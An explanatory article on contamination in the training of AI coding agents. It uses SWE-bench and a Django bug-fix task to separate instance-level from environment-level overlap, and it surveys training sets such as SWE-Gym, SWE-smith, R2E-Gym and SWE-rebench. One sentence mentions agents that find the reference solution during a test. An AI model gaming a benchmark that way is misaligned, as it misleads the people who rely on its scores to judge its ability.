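# Environment-level and instance-level contamination in the training of AI agents

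## How coding agents are trained and scored

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search a software project's files, run commands, edit code and submit a change. Developers measure coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic grader, and train them on larger sets of practice tasks that often closely resemble the benchmark tasks. Contamination is training that raises an agent's benchmark score above the level it could reach on equally hard work elsewhere. In instance-level contamination, the agent trained on the benchmark's own tasks, their solutions or close copies of them. In environment-level contamination, the agent trained on other tasks that share the benchmark's software projects, task type or tools, and readers take the score as evidence of ability in other settings.

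Most of the evidence on both kinds of contamination comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, and from training sets that researchers modeled on it.

### One task from SWE-bench Verified

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected pull requests that the project's maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only those where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

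One of them is `django__django-11999`, from Django, a framework for building websites; 11999 is the pull request number. A programmer can limit a database field to a list of choices, each a stored value with a readable label. Django then gives the class a method that returns the label, so a field named `foo_bar` gets the method `get_foo_bar_display`. Ouwerkerk, in *Cannot override get_FOO_display() in Django 2.2+*, reported that programmers could no longer replace this method with a hand-written one. In Ouwerkerk's example, the hand-written method returns "something". Django 2.1 used that method, but Django 2.2 overwrote it and returned the label.

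The task has five parts:

- The repository at a commit: all of Django's code as it stood at commit 8463390527, just before the fix.
- The issue text: Ouwerkerk's title and report, with the example.
- The gold patch: the human-written change that fixed the issue. The old code installed the generated method on every class, whatever the class already contained. The merged change, Django's *Fixed #30931 -- Restored ability to override Model.get_FIELD_display()*, puts a check in front, so that Django installs its own method only if the class has none of that name. Leaving aside a release note and the new test, it adds six lines and removes two.
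- Tests that must go from failing to passing: the new `test_overriding_FIELD_display` defines a class much like Ouwerkerk's and checks that the method returns "something".
- Tests that must keep passing: older tests of behaviour that already worked. `test_iterator_choices`, the new test's neighbour in the same file, is a test of this sort.

The agent receives the repository and the issue text, but not the gold patch, the new test or the discussion under the ticket. The discussion would give away the answer, because a developer, Sergey Fedoseev, posted almost exactly the eventual check in the eighth comment. Carlton Gibson, who had taken on the ticket, argued against it for some time and wanted to document a workaround instead.

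The benchmark's scripts apply the agent's patch to the repository and run both sets of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, but the patch does not have to resemble the gold patch. The resolve rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks, so on a benchmark of 500 tasks, each resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate. In the first tests by Jimenez and colleagues, in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks.

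Flaws in the benchmark caused some of that low score. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that it had hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each one. They flagged many for vague issue texts or for tests that would reject a correct fix. For example, the hidden test in one scikit-learn task requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording isn't in the issue. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified, the version that most later work uses.

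SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow set of tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and over 80% come from five projects. Annotators had judged that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

The screening also missed some faulty tasks. Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models had failed to solve them reliably, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among the other 362. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a repair is good. The gold patch for `django__django-11999` introduced a check that, according to a later ticket on Django's tracker, caused a new bug in classes that inherit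 from other classes.

### What the harness does during an attempt

A language model only produces text, so a program called the harness (many papers call it a scaffold) turns that text into work on a repository. The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs the control loop. At each turn, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one action, such as a shell command or an edit to a file. The harness carries out the action on a private copy of the repository and sends back the tool's output. When the model submits or hits a limit, the harness sends the grader the patch, which is the difference between the old and new files.

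*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent's attempt at `django__django-11999`. The agent listed the repository, then searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/` and found two files. It opened the one that defines fields, found the line that installs the generated method unconditionally, briefly viewed the supporting code in the other file, and added a check. The attempt took 37 actions, compared with 217 when the researchers disguised the repository.

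A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' output. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports that trajectories are often 32,000 tokens or longer, where a token is a word or part of one. Most of a trajectory is searching, reading and checking, and the patch is a tiny part. All of it can be used for training.

A resolve rate measures a model and its harness together, and the choice of harness can change it a good deal. Brand and Denain cite GPT-4o scores of 23% with the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% with Agentless on the same benchmark. SWE-agent gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for syntax problems, and a search command. A model that can't call these tools properly fails the task even if it correctly identifies the bug.

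### Fine-tuning on successful trajectories

The simpler way to train on such tasks is by imitation. A strong model, the teacher, attempts a set of practice tasks inside a harness. Researchers discard the trajectories that fail the tests. They then fine-tune a weaker model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote next at each point in the remaining trajectories. This is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

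In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained student models on successful trajectories that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced on SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 practice tasks in the style of SWE-bench. There were only 491 such trajectories, averaging about 19 turns each, but training on them raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. *SWE-smith* (2025), whose practice tasks are mostly artificial bugs, uses much the same procedure. A strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts the tasks in SWE-agent, and the student trains only on the trajectories that resolved their task.

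A student model trained by imitation picks up how the teacher phrases a search, which files it opens first and how it formats a tool call, along with whatever it learns about fixing bugs. The tests filter whole trajectories, but they don't show which steps within a trajectory were good. The student also seldom does much better than its teacher.

One way to try to get past the ceiling is to train the model on its own successes. Pan and colleagues tried a basic form of this, adding 868 successful trajectories from their fine-tuned student model to the original 491 and training again from the base model. The score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They left large-scale reinforcement learning to future work.

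### Reinforcement learning with a reward from the tests

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. It makes several independent attempts at each task, and each attempt receives a reward based on the tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

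"Better" needs a yardstick, because a success on an easy task means less than a success on a hard one. A common choice is the group-relative advantage, which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the advantage of attempt *i* in a group with rewards R₁ to R_G is

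Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where G is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, so the group as a whole pulls the model neither up nor down; it only shifts weight from the six failures to the two successes. (Some programs divide by G − 1 when they compute the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. The dependence on this convention comes up in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method.)

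If only one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt's advantage rises to +2.65, so rare successes carry the most weight. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that task in that round. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In practice, the model learns from tasks it can solve some of the time, and a model that starts out too weak has almost nothing to learn from.

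The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If an agent in training solved `django__django-11999` in two attempts out of eight, every token in the two successful attempts would receive +1.73, including the tokens for the decisive edit, the opening search under `django/db/models/` and each well-formed tool call. Searching that directory and writing well-formed tool calls are also useful on many other Django tasks.

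The same data can serve both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because a repository's working tests can be used to filter a teacher's trajectories or to compute rewards. The original SWE-Gym and SWE-smith papers relied mainly on fine-tuning, and later groups used the same kind of data for reinforcement learning. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), Yuan, Wu and colleagues had models attempt 1,600 SWE-smith tasks eight times each. They computed the reward from the submitted patch and gave 0 to any attempt that ended without one. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on Claude's trajectories improved from 13.4% to 16.4% on SWE-bench Verified after one pass through the tasks in a standard setup, and to 16.8% in the researchers' own lighter setup. *SWE-Master* (2026) pooled SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and two similar datasets, and recorded 3 to 12 attempts per issue and their rewards for use in later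 training stages.

### Contamination in the ordinary sense

The ticket with Fedoseev's suggestion, the merged change and the new test for `django__django-11999` are all on the public web. A language model trained on a broad scrape of the web may well have been trained on some of this material before anyone trained it as an agent. People ordinarily use "contamination" to mean this presence of test material in the training data. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that large models were likely to be contaminated in this way.

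By February 2026, OpenAI had direct evidence of contamination. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares the problem to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code when given only a task's identifier.

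Memory of this kind helps most when the tests are unfair. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

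The standard precaution is to keep training and test material separate. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 when they fine-tuned their own model, SWE-Llama. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 Python projects, none of which were among the benchmark's 12. They trained on about 10,000 of these pairs, after leaving out those that were too long.

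## What counts as the same task and what counts as the same environment

SWE-Llama's training data came from projects outside SWE-bench, but each example still paired a GitHub issue with the code change that resolved it, as the benchmark does. Whether this overlap matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. Naming the parts of a test that can also appear in training makes that question easier to discuss precisely.

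### Repository, task and harness

Research on reinforcement learning already has a notation for this. In that field, a decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that adds a context, written *c*. The context works like the level number in a video game. It stays the same throughout an attempt, and it settles where the agent starts, what it can see, what its actions do and what earns a reward. Developers train the agent on one set of contexts, C_train, and test it on another, C_test. Slightly simplified, the test score is

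J(π) = E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from C_test

where π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and R(π, c) is the reward it can expect in context c.

For a coding agent, the context is a triple:

c = (r, t, h)

Here r is the repository, t is the task (the starting commit, the issue text and the hidden tests) and h is the harness. In the running example, r is Django, t is `django__django-11999` and h might be SWE-agent. The tests give a reward of 1 or 0, so J is the expected resolve rate. Any task can run under any harness, but each task belongs to one repository, so reusing a task always reuses its repository.

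The harness fits this scheme less easily. Kirk and colleagues assume that the agent has the same set of actions in every context, but SWE-agent offers commands that other harnesses lack. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models for agent work, avoids this problem by placing the boundary between agent and environment at the text the model generates. An action is then whatever text the model writes, under any harness, and running tools, trimming the conversation history and managing memory belong to the environment.

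*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) draws the line differently. It counts the tools as part of the environment but the harness's prompting, memory and control logic as part of the agent, so a new harness makes a new agent. MiniMax's line is more convenient here because training changes the model's weights, and the question is which effects of that training carry over from one harness to another. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, also varied task and harness separately. They tested models on tasks absent from training, under four harnesses used in training and one that was not.

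### The two definitions

Take a test situation (r, t, h), and write F(t) for the family that t belongs to, such as GitHub issues with hidden tests.

- Instance-level contamination: the training data contain t itself, its solution or a close copy of either. The harness makes no difference, and the data need not come from an agent. A web page with the gold patch is enough.
- Environment-level contamination: the training data contain a different task t′ with the same repository (r′ = r), the same family (F(t′) = F(t)) or the same harness (h′ = h), and someone reads the score as evidence of ability in places where the shared part is different.

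An agent that trains on the exact test task also gets practice with that task's repository and task family, so any resulting rise in its score does not come entirely from recalling the answer.

In Kirk and colleagues' terms, training on the test task means that C_train and C_test overlap. Reinforcement learning researchers long did this openly, for instance by testing Atari agents on the games they had trained on. Testing on new tasks in a shared environment is more like testing on unseen game levels from the generator that made the training levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend this kind of test as the field's normal standard, but they say it doesn't test generalization "beyond avoiding memorising".

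They also describe an intermediate case, combinatorial interpolation, in which a test combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. For example, an agent might train with varying gravity and fixed friction, then with varying friction and fixed gravity, and be tested with both changed. A coding agent would be in this position if it had trained on Django issues in OpenHands (another harness) and on SymPy issues in SWE-agent, and were then given a new Django issue in SWE-agent.

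Both kinds of contamination happen during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes cases where an agent instead finds the reference solution during the test.

### Grades of overlap

The table shows how close a training task can come to `django__django-11999`, and what an agent could carry over from it.

| Overlap | Example of a training task | What the agent can carry over | Kind |
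|---|---|---|---|
| Identical task | The same issue, commit and tests | The answer: check for an existing method before installing the generated one | Instance |
| Paraphrase or port | Ouwerkerk's report in other words, or the same bug in a later version of Django | The idea of the fix, and perhaps the exact lines | Instance |
| Another task in the same repository | A different Django issue about database fields | Knowledge of where code lives, such as field definitions under `django/db/models/` | Environment |
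| Another task of the same family | A SymPy issue with hidden tests | Working habits: reproduce the bug, search, make a small edit, run the tests | Environment |
| Same harness | Any task in SWE-agent | Command syntax: how to search, page through a file, edit and submit | Environment |

One of the methods in *SWE-smith* could produce a port. A language model receives the code changes from a merged pull request and rewrites the affected files in the project's current version to undo them. Applying this method to Django's fix would bring Ouwerkerk's bug back in a newer version of Django, with a new issue text but essentially the original answer. The SWE-smith team didn't do this to Django, because they excluded all 12 SWE-bench projects from their training set.

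A training task can share any combination of repository, task family and harness with the test. SWE-smith's own tasks, when attempted in SWE-agent, share the harness and much of the task format with a SWE-bench test run in SWE-agent, but not the repository. A task that involves writing Django's documentation in a different harness would share only the repository with a SWE-bench test based on Django.

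The line between a copied task and a shared repository is also less clear than it looks in the table. For example, a later ticket was opened for a new bug that was traced to the fix for `django__django-11999`. A training task made from that ticket would start from code that already includes the fix, which is the answer to the earlier task, in the part of the file that the agent has to repair. This is instance-level contamination by the definition above, but the two tasks have different issue texts, tests and gold patches, and comparing the issue texts might well miss the connection.

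Similarity comes in degrees, so separating contamination from acceptable overlap requires a cut-off. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into practice environments for agents, scored pairs of tasks for similarity and counted 4 or more as contamination. It kept tasks linked by such scores, directly or through a chain of other tasks, on the same side of the split between training and test. But 98.2% of the pairs scored 3, meaning that the two tasks used the same program and some of the same navigation for different goals, so this rule does not count sharing a program as contamination.

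### When a shared environment deserves the name

Training on the test tasks makes an agent's score unreliable for almost any purpose. Even saying that an agent is good at Django means that it can resolve Django issues it hasn't seen. If the agent trained on different tasks in the same environment, its score can still be good evidence of how well it handles new Django issues, but poor evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar codebases.

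Suppose, for illustration, that an agent practises on Django and afterwards resolves 60% of new Django issues, but only 40% of equally hard issues in projects it never practised on. On a benchmark that is half Django and half unfamiliar projects, it scores 50%. Its result on the Django half is a fair estimate of how it will do on Django, but the overall score is 10 points too high as an estimate of how it will do in a repository it has never worked on. SWE-bench Verified has a similar makeup, with nearly half of its tasks coming from Django.

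For the general result in *SWE-smith*, the team kept SWE-bench's projects out of the training data. In a separate experiment, they deliberately trained on one of those projects, SymPy, and presented the higher SymPy score as a benefit that came with little loss of performance elsewhere. The two choices are consistent, because a company with one large codebase wants an agent that knows that codebase, and training on it is an obvious way to get one.

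Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) argue in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that the same sort of advantage threatens the benchmark's validity. They found that models were better at locating bugs in SWE-bench's repositories than in other popular projects, and they take this as a sign that the scores are partly inflated. Their concern is that people use SWE-bench Verified to judge general software engineering ability, but a model that has adapted to the structure and typical problems of the benchmark's 12 projects may not have skills that transfer to other projects.

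Familiarity is part of skill, and benefiting from it isn't cheating. A programmer who has spent ten years on Django fixes Django bugs faster than a newcomer, but that speed is not a good basis for predicting how fast they would work in an unfamiliar codebase.

It is harder to say how much overlap counts as contamination. Every SWE-bench task is in Python, and every serious coding model has trained on a great deal of Python. If any overlap with the test counted, every score would be contaminated. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) raises a similar problem for language models in general: internet-scale training data probably include samples of almost any task, so the threshold for contamination is blurry. This is why the definition of environment-level contamination includes the claim that the score is used to support. Practice in Python doesn't inflate a score read as a measure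 of fixing bugs in Python, but it might inflate one read as a measure of fixing bugs in any language.

The same reasoning applies to harnesses. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside trained its two coding models with reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. A score from that harness is good evidence of how the product performs. It is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a different harness, although the earlier fine-tuning did include trajectories from other harnesses. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in a single harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. For example, it may depend on the harness to prompt it to reflect or to stop. *Orchard* (2026) reports an extreme case, a model whose output was invalid in every harness tested except its own. Its score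 in its own harness was valid, but was not evidence that it could fix bugs with other tools.

Some benchmarks deliberately use the same environment for training and testing. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience on business tasks. Each of its groups has five training tasks and five test tasks in one business environment. If the training and test tasks had nothing in common, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent was bad at learning, because it would have had nothing useful to learn. The designers also worry about too much overlap, because if a training task demonstrates the whole procedure that a test task requires, a better score may only mean that the agent reused a template.

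A shared environment is contamination when the claim based on a score extends beyond what training and test share. Most people who quote a SWE-bench Verified score mean something broader than skill at a dozen Python projects, so training on those projects usually counts as contamination. A developer who has trained on them can still report the score honestly, but should disclose the training and claim only skill at those projects.

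### Other names for the distinction

The vocabulary isn't settled. Developers who say they have decontaminated their training data often mean that they have looked for copied tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, comparing the texts of individual tasks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Practice on the same family of tasks is called "training on the test task", which is easy to misread as training on the test's actual items.

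Liang and colleagues infer instance-specific memorization when a model does worse on newer issues from the same repositories, and repository-bias memorization when it does worse on projects outside SWE-bench. Repository bias covers only part of environment-level contamination, since it leaves out the harness and the task family. "Memorization" is also a stronger word than the comparison supports. Liang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, and a model may find its way around Django because it has learned how the project is organized, without remembering specific code.

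Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect on scores, whatever the cause. In their definition, a model M is contaminated on a benchmark D, relative to a reference benchmark, if

S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)) > δ

where S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are the model's scores on the two benchmarks and δ is a chosen tolerance. The function H corrects for differences in difficulty. It uses the results of other models to convert a score on the reference benchmark into the score to expect on D. In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on D. It actually gets 72% on D, so the contamination is worth 35 percentage points.

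The choice of reference benchmark determines which type of contamination the formula measures:

- Syntax-specific: the reference contains the same questions in other words, and the model does worse on them. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this the worst type.
- Sample-specific: the reference contains new questions from the same distribution.
- Benchmark-specific: the reference is a different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems. They call this by far the least severe type and say that it needs careful interpretation, because even small differences between benchmarks can affect performance.

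The syntax-specific and sample-specific types both correspond to instance-level contamination, but environment-level contamination has no exact counterpart. For SWE-bench, a sample-specific reference would be a set of new issues from the same 12 projects, attempted in the same harness. An agent that knows Django well would do about equally well on the old and new issues, so the comparison wouldn't detect its advantage. A benchmark-specific comparison could, but only if the second benchmark used other repositories. If the second benchmark also changed the task family and the harness, the gap in scores wouldn't show whether familiarity with the repositories, the task family or the harness had helped.

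Statistics has a close analogue in what it calls group leakage. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built artificial prediction problems with different kinds of leak. In one problem, each public test row has near-duplicates in the training data with the same target value, much like a copied task. In another, the rows belong to entities, such as users or devices, that appear in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict is

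y = β·x + b_e + noise

where β·x is the part that a model can learn from the features x, and b_e is a quirk of entity e that shows only in the known values for that entity. If each entity is a repository, b_e is the advantage of having worked on Django before. Prasad and colleagues count the use of b_e as cheating because their hidden test contains only new entities, where it is no help. If the hidden test had contained the same entities again, using b_e would have been sensible modelling.

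## What SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and later training sets share with SWE-bench

Most teams that build training sets for coding agents leave out SWE-bench's 12 repositories. This excludes the benchmark's tasks and codebases, but training and evaluation can still share a task family and a harness. Several teams reused SWE-bench's scripts or its grading method, and those that trained agents generally tested them in the harness used for training.

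### SWE-Gym: new repositories, SWE-bench's scripts

SWE-Gym, which appeared in December 2024, was the first public training set to combine real GitHub issues with working tests. Pan and colleagues began with 358 Python projects that had more than 500 GitHub stars and more than 500 pull requests. They ran SWE-bench's extraction script on these projects and got 64,689 candidate tasks, none of which had a working installation. They picked 11 projects with many candidates and installed the dependencies by hand, which took about 200 hours. They then ran SWE-bench's validation script, which left 2,438 tasks.

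None of SWE-Gym's 11 projects is among SWE-bench's 12, and Pan and colleagues say they kept the two sets separate to avoid contamination. The tasks are still much like SWE-bench's. The issue text averages 240 words, against 195 in SWE-bench, and an average of 10 tests must go from failing to passing, against 9. The codebases average about 341,000 lines outside their tests, against 364,000. But the gold patches are larger, averaging 70 edited lines against 33.

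Models scored lower on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because SWE-Gym includes difficult projects, such as the data analysis library pandas, and because existing models and harnesses may be overfitted to SWE-bench. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

The 491 trajectories used for fine-tuning came from the OpenHands harness, and the trained models also attempted SWE-bench in OpenHands. A second experiment used Moatless Tools, a harness that takes the model through fixed stages, for both training and testing. The trained agents therefore had familiar tools, prompts and task format on SWE-bench, although its projects were absent from their SWE-Gym training.

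### SWE-smith: many bugs in one copy of each project

SWE-bench's procedure is hard to scale because few pull requests both resolve an issue and change the tests, and each task needs its own installation. *SWE-smith*, released in April 2025, reversed the order by installing a project once and then putting many bugs into it.

SWE-smith started from the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the Python package index, and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars and all 12 SWE-bench projects. According to Pan and colleagues, SWE-bench also focused on the 5,000 most downloaded packages. The training set therefore shares no projects with the benchmark, but both consist of popular, well-tested Python libraries.

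The team made bugs in four ways:

- **Model-written bugs (22,060 tasks).** In most cases a language model received a function and instructions to put a mistake in it. In 4,173 cases it saw only the function's header and description and wrote the function afresh. Nobody asked for a mistake in these cases, but some of the new versions were wrong.
- **Procedural changes (15,641 tasks).** A program parsed a function into a tree of statements and expressions and made random edits, such as removing a loop or changing an operator.
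- **Combined bugs (10,092 tasks).** The team merged several bugs from the same file or module into one task.
- **Inverted pull requests (2,344 tasks).** A model undid an old pull request in the project's current code.

SWE-smith ran each project's tests on every candidate bug and kept only those that made at least one passing test fail. A model then used the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output to write a GitHub-style issue, with code to reproduce the failure. This produced 50,137 tasks in 128 projects. Fewer than 5% of them derive directly from a real pull request, but as in SWE-bench, an agent receives a repository and an issue text, and tests determine whether it succeeded.

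Excluding whole projects matters more with this method than with SWE-Gym's. Inverting a pull request is one way to bring back Ouwerkerk's bug, but a model told to break Django's function for installing display methods might well do the same by deleting the check that the fix added, even if nobody had used the original issue or pull request. A filter that removed only known SWE-bench issues would miss the resulting task.

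*SWE-smith* used SWE-agent to install the projects, collect the teacher's trajectories and test the trained models. Trajectory collection and testing also had the same limit of 75 steps.

### Thousands of attempts in one codebase

To run a task, a harness needs a container image, which is a ready-to-run copy of the project with its dependencies installed. SWE-bench has one image per task, while SWE-smith has one per project, shared by all of that project's tasks. SWE-smith's whole set takes 295 gigabytes of disk space. The SWE-smith paper estimates that 50,000 tasks built with SWE-bench's method would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

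An agent training on SWE-smith also sees the same code repeatedly, because all the tasks for a project start from one version of it. Each task introduces a bug by changing a small part of that version, with a median edit of five lines. SWE-bench's Django tasks, by contrast, start from many different commits spread over years of development.

*SWE-smith* reports an average of 381 tasks per project. (Dividing its total by 128 gives 392, a small discrepancy.) In reinforcement learning with eight attempts per task, the number of attempts in one project would be

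381 tasks × 8 attempts = 3,048

Pandas has the most tasks, 2,277, so eight attempts at each would make 18,216 attempts. The agent would search nearly the same files in each one. Rewarding the successful attempts would strengthen the agent's correct guesses about where code is located in pandas, as well as its skill at repairing bugs.

These figures describe what the dataset allows, and actual training runs have used less of it. The original SWE-smith model trained on 5,016 trajectories, with at most three per task, which is about 39 per project if they were spread evenly over the 128 projects. The run by Yuan and colleagues made eight attempts at each of 1,600 tasks, or 100 attempts per project on the same assumption.

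None of this practice took place in SWE-bench's repositories, so the agent can't have learned Django's codebase from it. But SWE-smith does include pandas, the source of nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks, so an agent trained heavily on SWE-smith would have an advantage if someone used SWE-Gym as a benchmark. Anyone can also run SWE-smith's published tools on the 12 SWE-bench projects it excluded, as the SWE-smith team did with SymPy in a separate experiment.

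### R2E-Gym: two versions with different overlap

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built tasks from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. Most commits have no matching issue, so this gave far more material than requiring one would have. It kept only commits that changed at most five files and 100 lines outside the tests. Where a commit had no suitable tests, a model that could see the correct fix wrote some. A model also wrote the issue text from the commit, the tests and the test results, and was told to write as a person would and not to reveal the solution.

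The full R2E-Gym set has 8,135 tasks, of which 3,557 (44%) come from repositories that are also in SWE-bench. Jain and colleagues removed those tasks for their training experiments, which left 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories. Some of the removed tasks could be SWE-bench tasks under another description, since a SWE-bench gold patch is also part of its project's commit history. Developers who report training on "R2E-Gym" therefore need to say whether they used the full set or the subset.

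Jain and colleagues trained and tested their agent in the same harness, a simplified version of OpenHands. They trained a second agent to write tests, and those tests helped choose the best of up to 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. The second agent's prompt contains sample code from Django that shows how to configure the framework and set up a test. Jain and colleagues report that the sample improved test writing on about 2% of problems, partly by supplying knowledge that the base model lacked.

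The prompt gave the test-writing agent some knowledge of Django, which the team had removed from the training data. This isn't contamination as defined here, because a prompt isn't training. The team's headline score of 51% depends on the test-writing agent, but their score of 34.4% for single attempts doesn't.

### SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE: thousands of repositories

SWE-Gym was limited to 11 repositories because people had to install each project by hand. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to read each project's files, write installation instructions, and correct them when they failed. It started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues and produced 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. Its method is otherwise close to SWE-bench's.

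SWE-bench also influenced the quality control. Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the human annotations from SWE-bench Verified to label each new task for clarity, difficulty and fairness of the tests. People who filter the dataset by these labels select tasks that resemble those OpenAI's annotators approved.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, from more than 3,600 repositories. An agent works out the installation steps once per repository. Three language models then judge each issue text by a rubric adapted from SWE-bench Verified, and a task stays only if all three find the text clear enough. Another 120,000 tasks use problem descriptions that a model wrote from pull requests.

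The collection filters listed for the two versions cover things like licences, languages, stars, linked issues and changes to tests. Neither list mentions SWE-bench's repositories. The data may or may not include them, so anyone who trains on either version and reports a SWE-bench score should check.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the dataset Scale-SWE, and state in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* that they excluded every pull request from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. They did this before most of their other filtering. They produced 100,000 tasks in 5,200 repositories from about 23,000 candidate repositories and 6 million pull requests. One agent installs the project, a second writes tests and a third writes the problem description. The tests follow SWE-bench's protocol. The researchers did all the training and testing in OpenHands.

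Datasets that share this protocol can still contain different kinds of bugs. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs in several datasets into ten types. SWE-smith skewed heavily towards logic errors and underrepresented interface mismatches, which are common in large codebases. Scale-SWE's bugs were spread more evenly across the types.

The newer datasets also spread practice over far more projects. The table gives averages, and the last column assumes eight attempts at every task.

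| Training set | Tasks per repository | Attempts per repository |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 222 | 1,773 |
| SWE-smith | 381 | 3,048 |
| R2E-Gym, without SWE-bench's projects | 458 | 3,662 |
| SWE-rebench | 6 | 49 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | about 9 | about 71 |
| Scale-SWE | 19 | about 154 |

Tasks can be distributed much less evenly across repositories than the averages suggest. While building the second version of SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues found that about 20% of repositories supplied roughly 80% of the tasks in widely used languages. Still, an agent has much less chance to learn any one codebase from Scale-SWE than from R2E-Gym, though it gets more practice at the task family. Eight attempts at each of Scale-SWE's tasks would give it 800,000 attempts at resolving an issue, each graded by hidden tests.

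### Arctic-SWE's check for overlap

Developers often pool several of these datasets, and contamination in any one of them carries over to the pool. For *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They kept 7,500 for reinforcement learning, after checking that the issue text, the tests and the gold patch agreed with each other. They also assembled a control set of 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed this check, and a third set of 4,889 tasks whose tests they strengthened. They screened all three sets against SWE-bench Verified in two ways.

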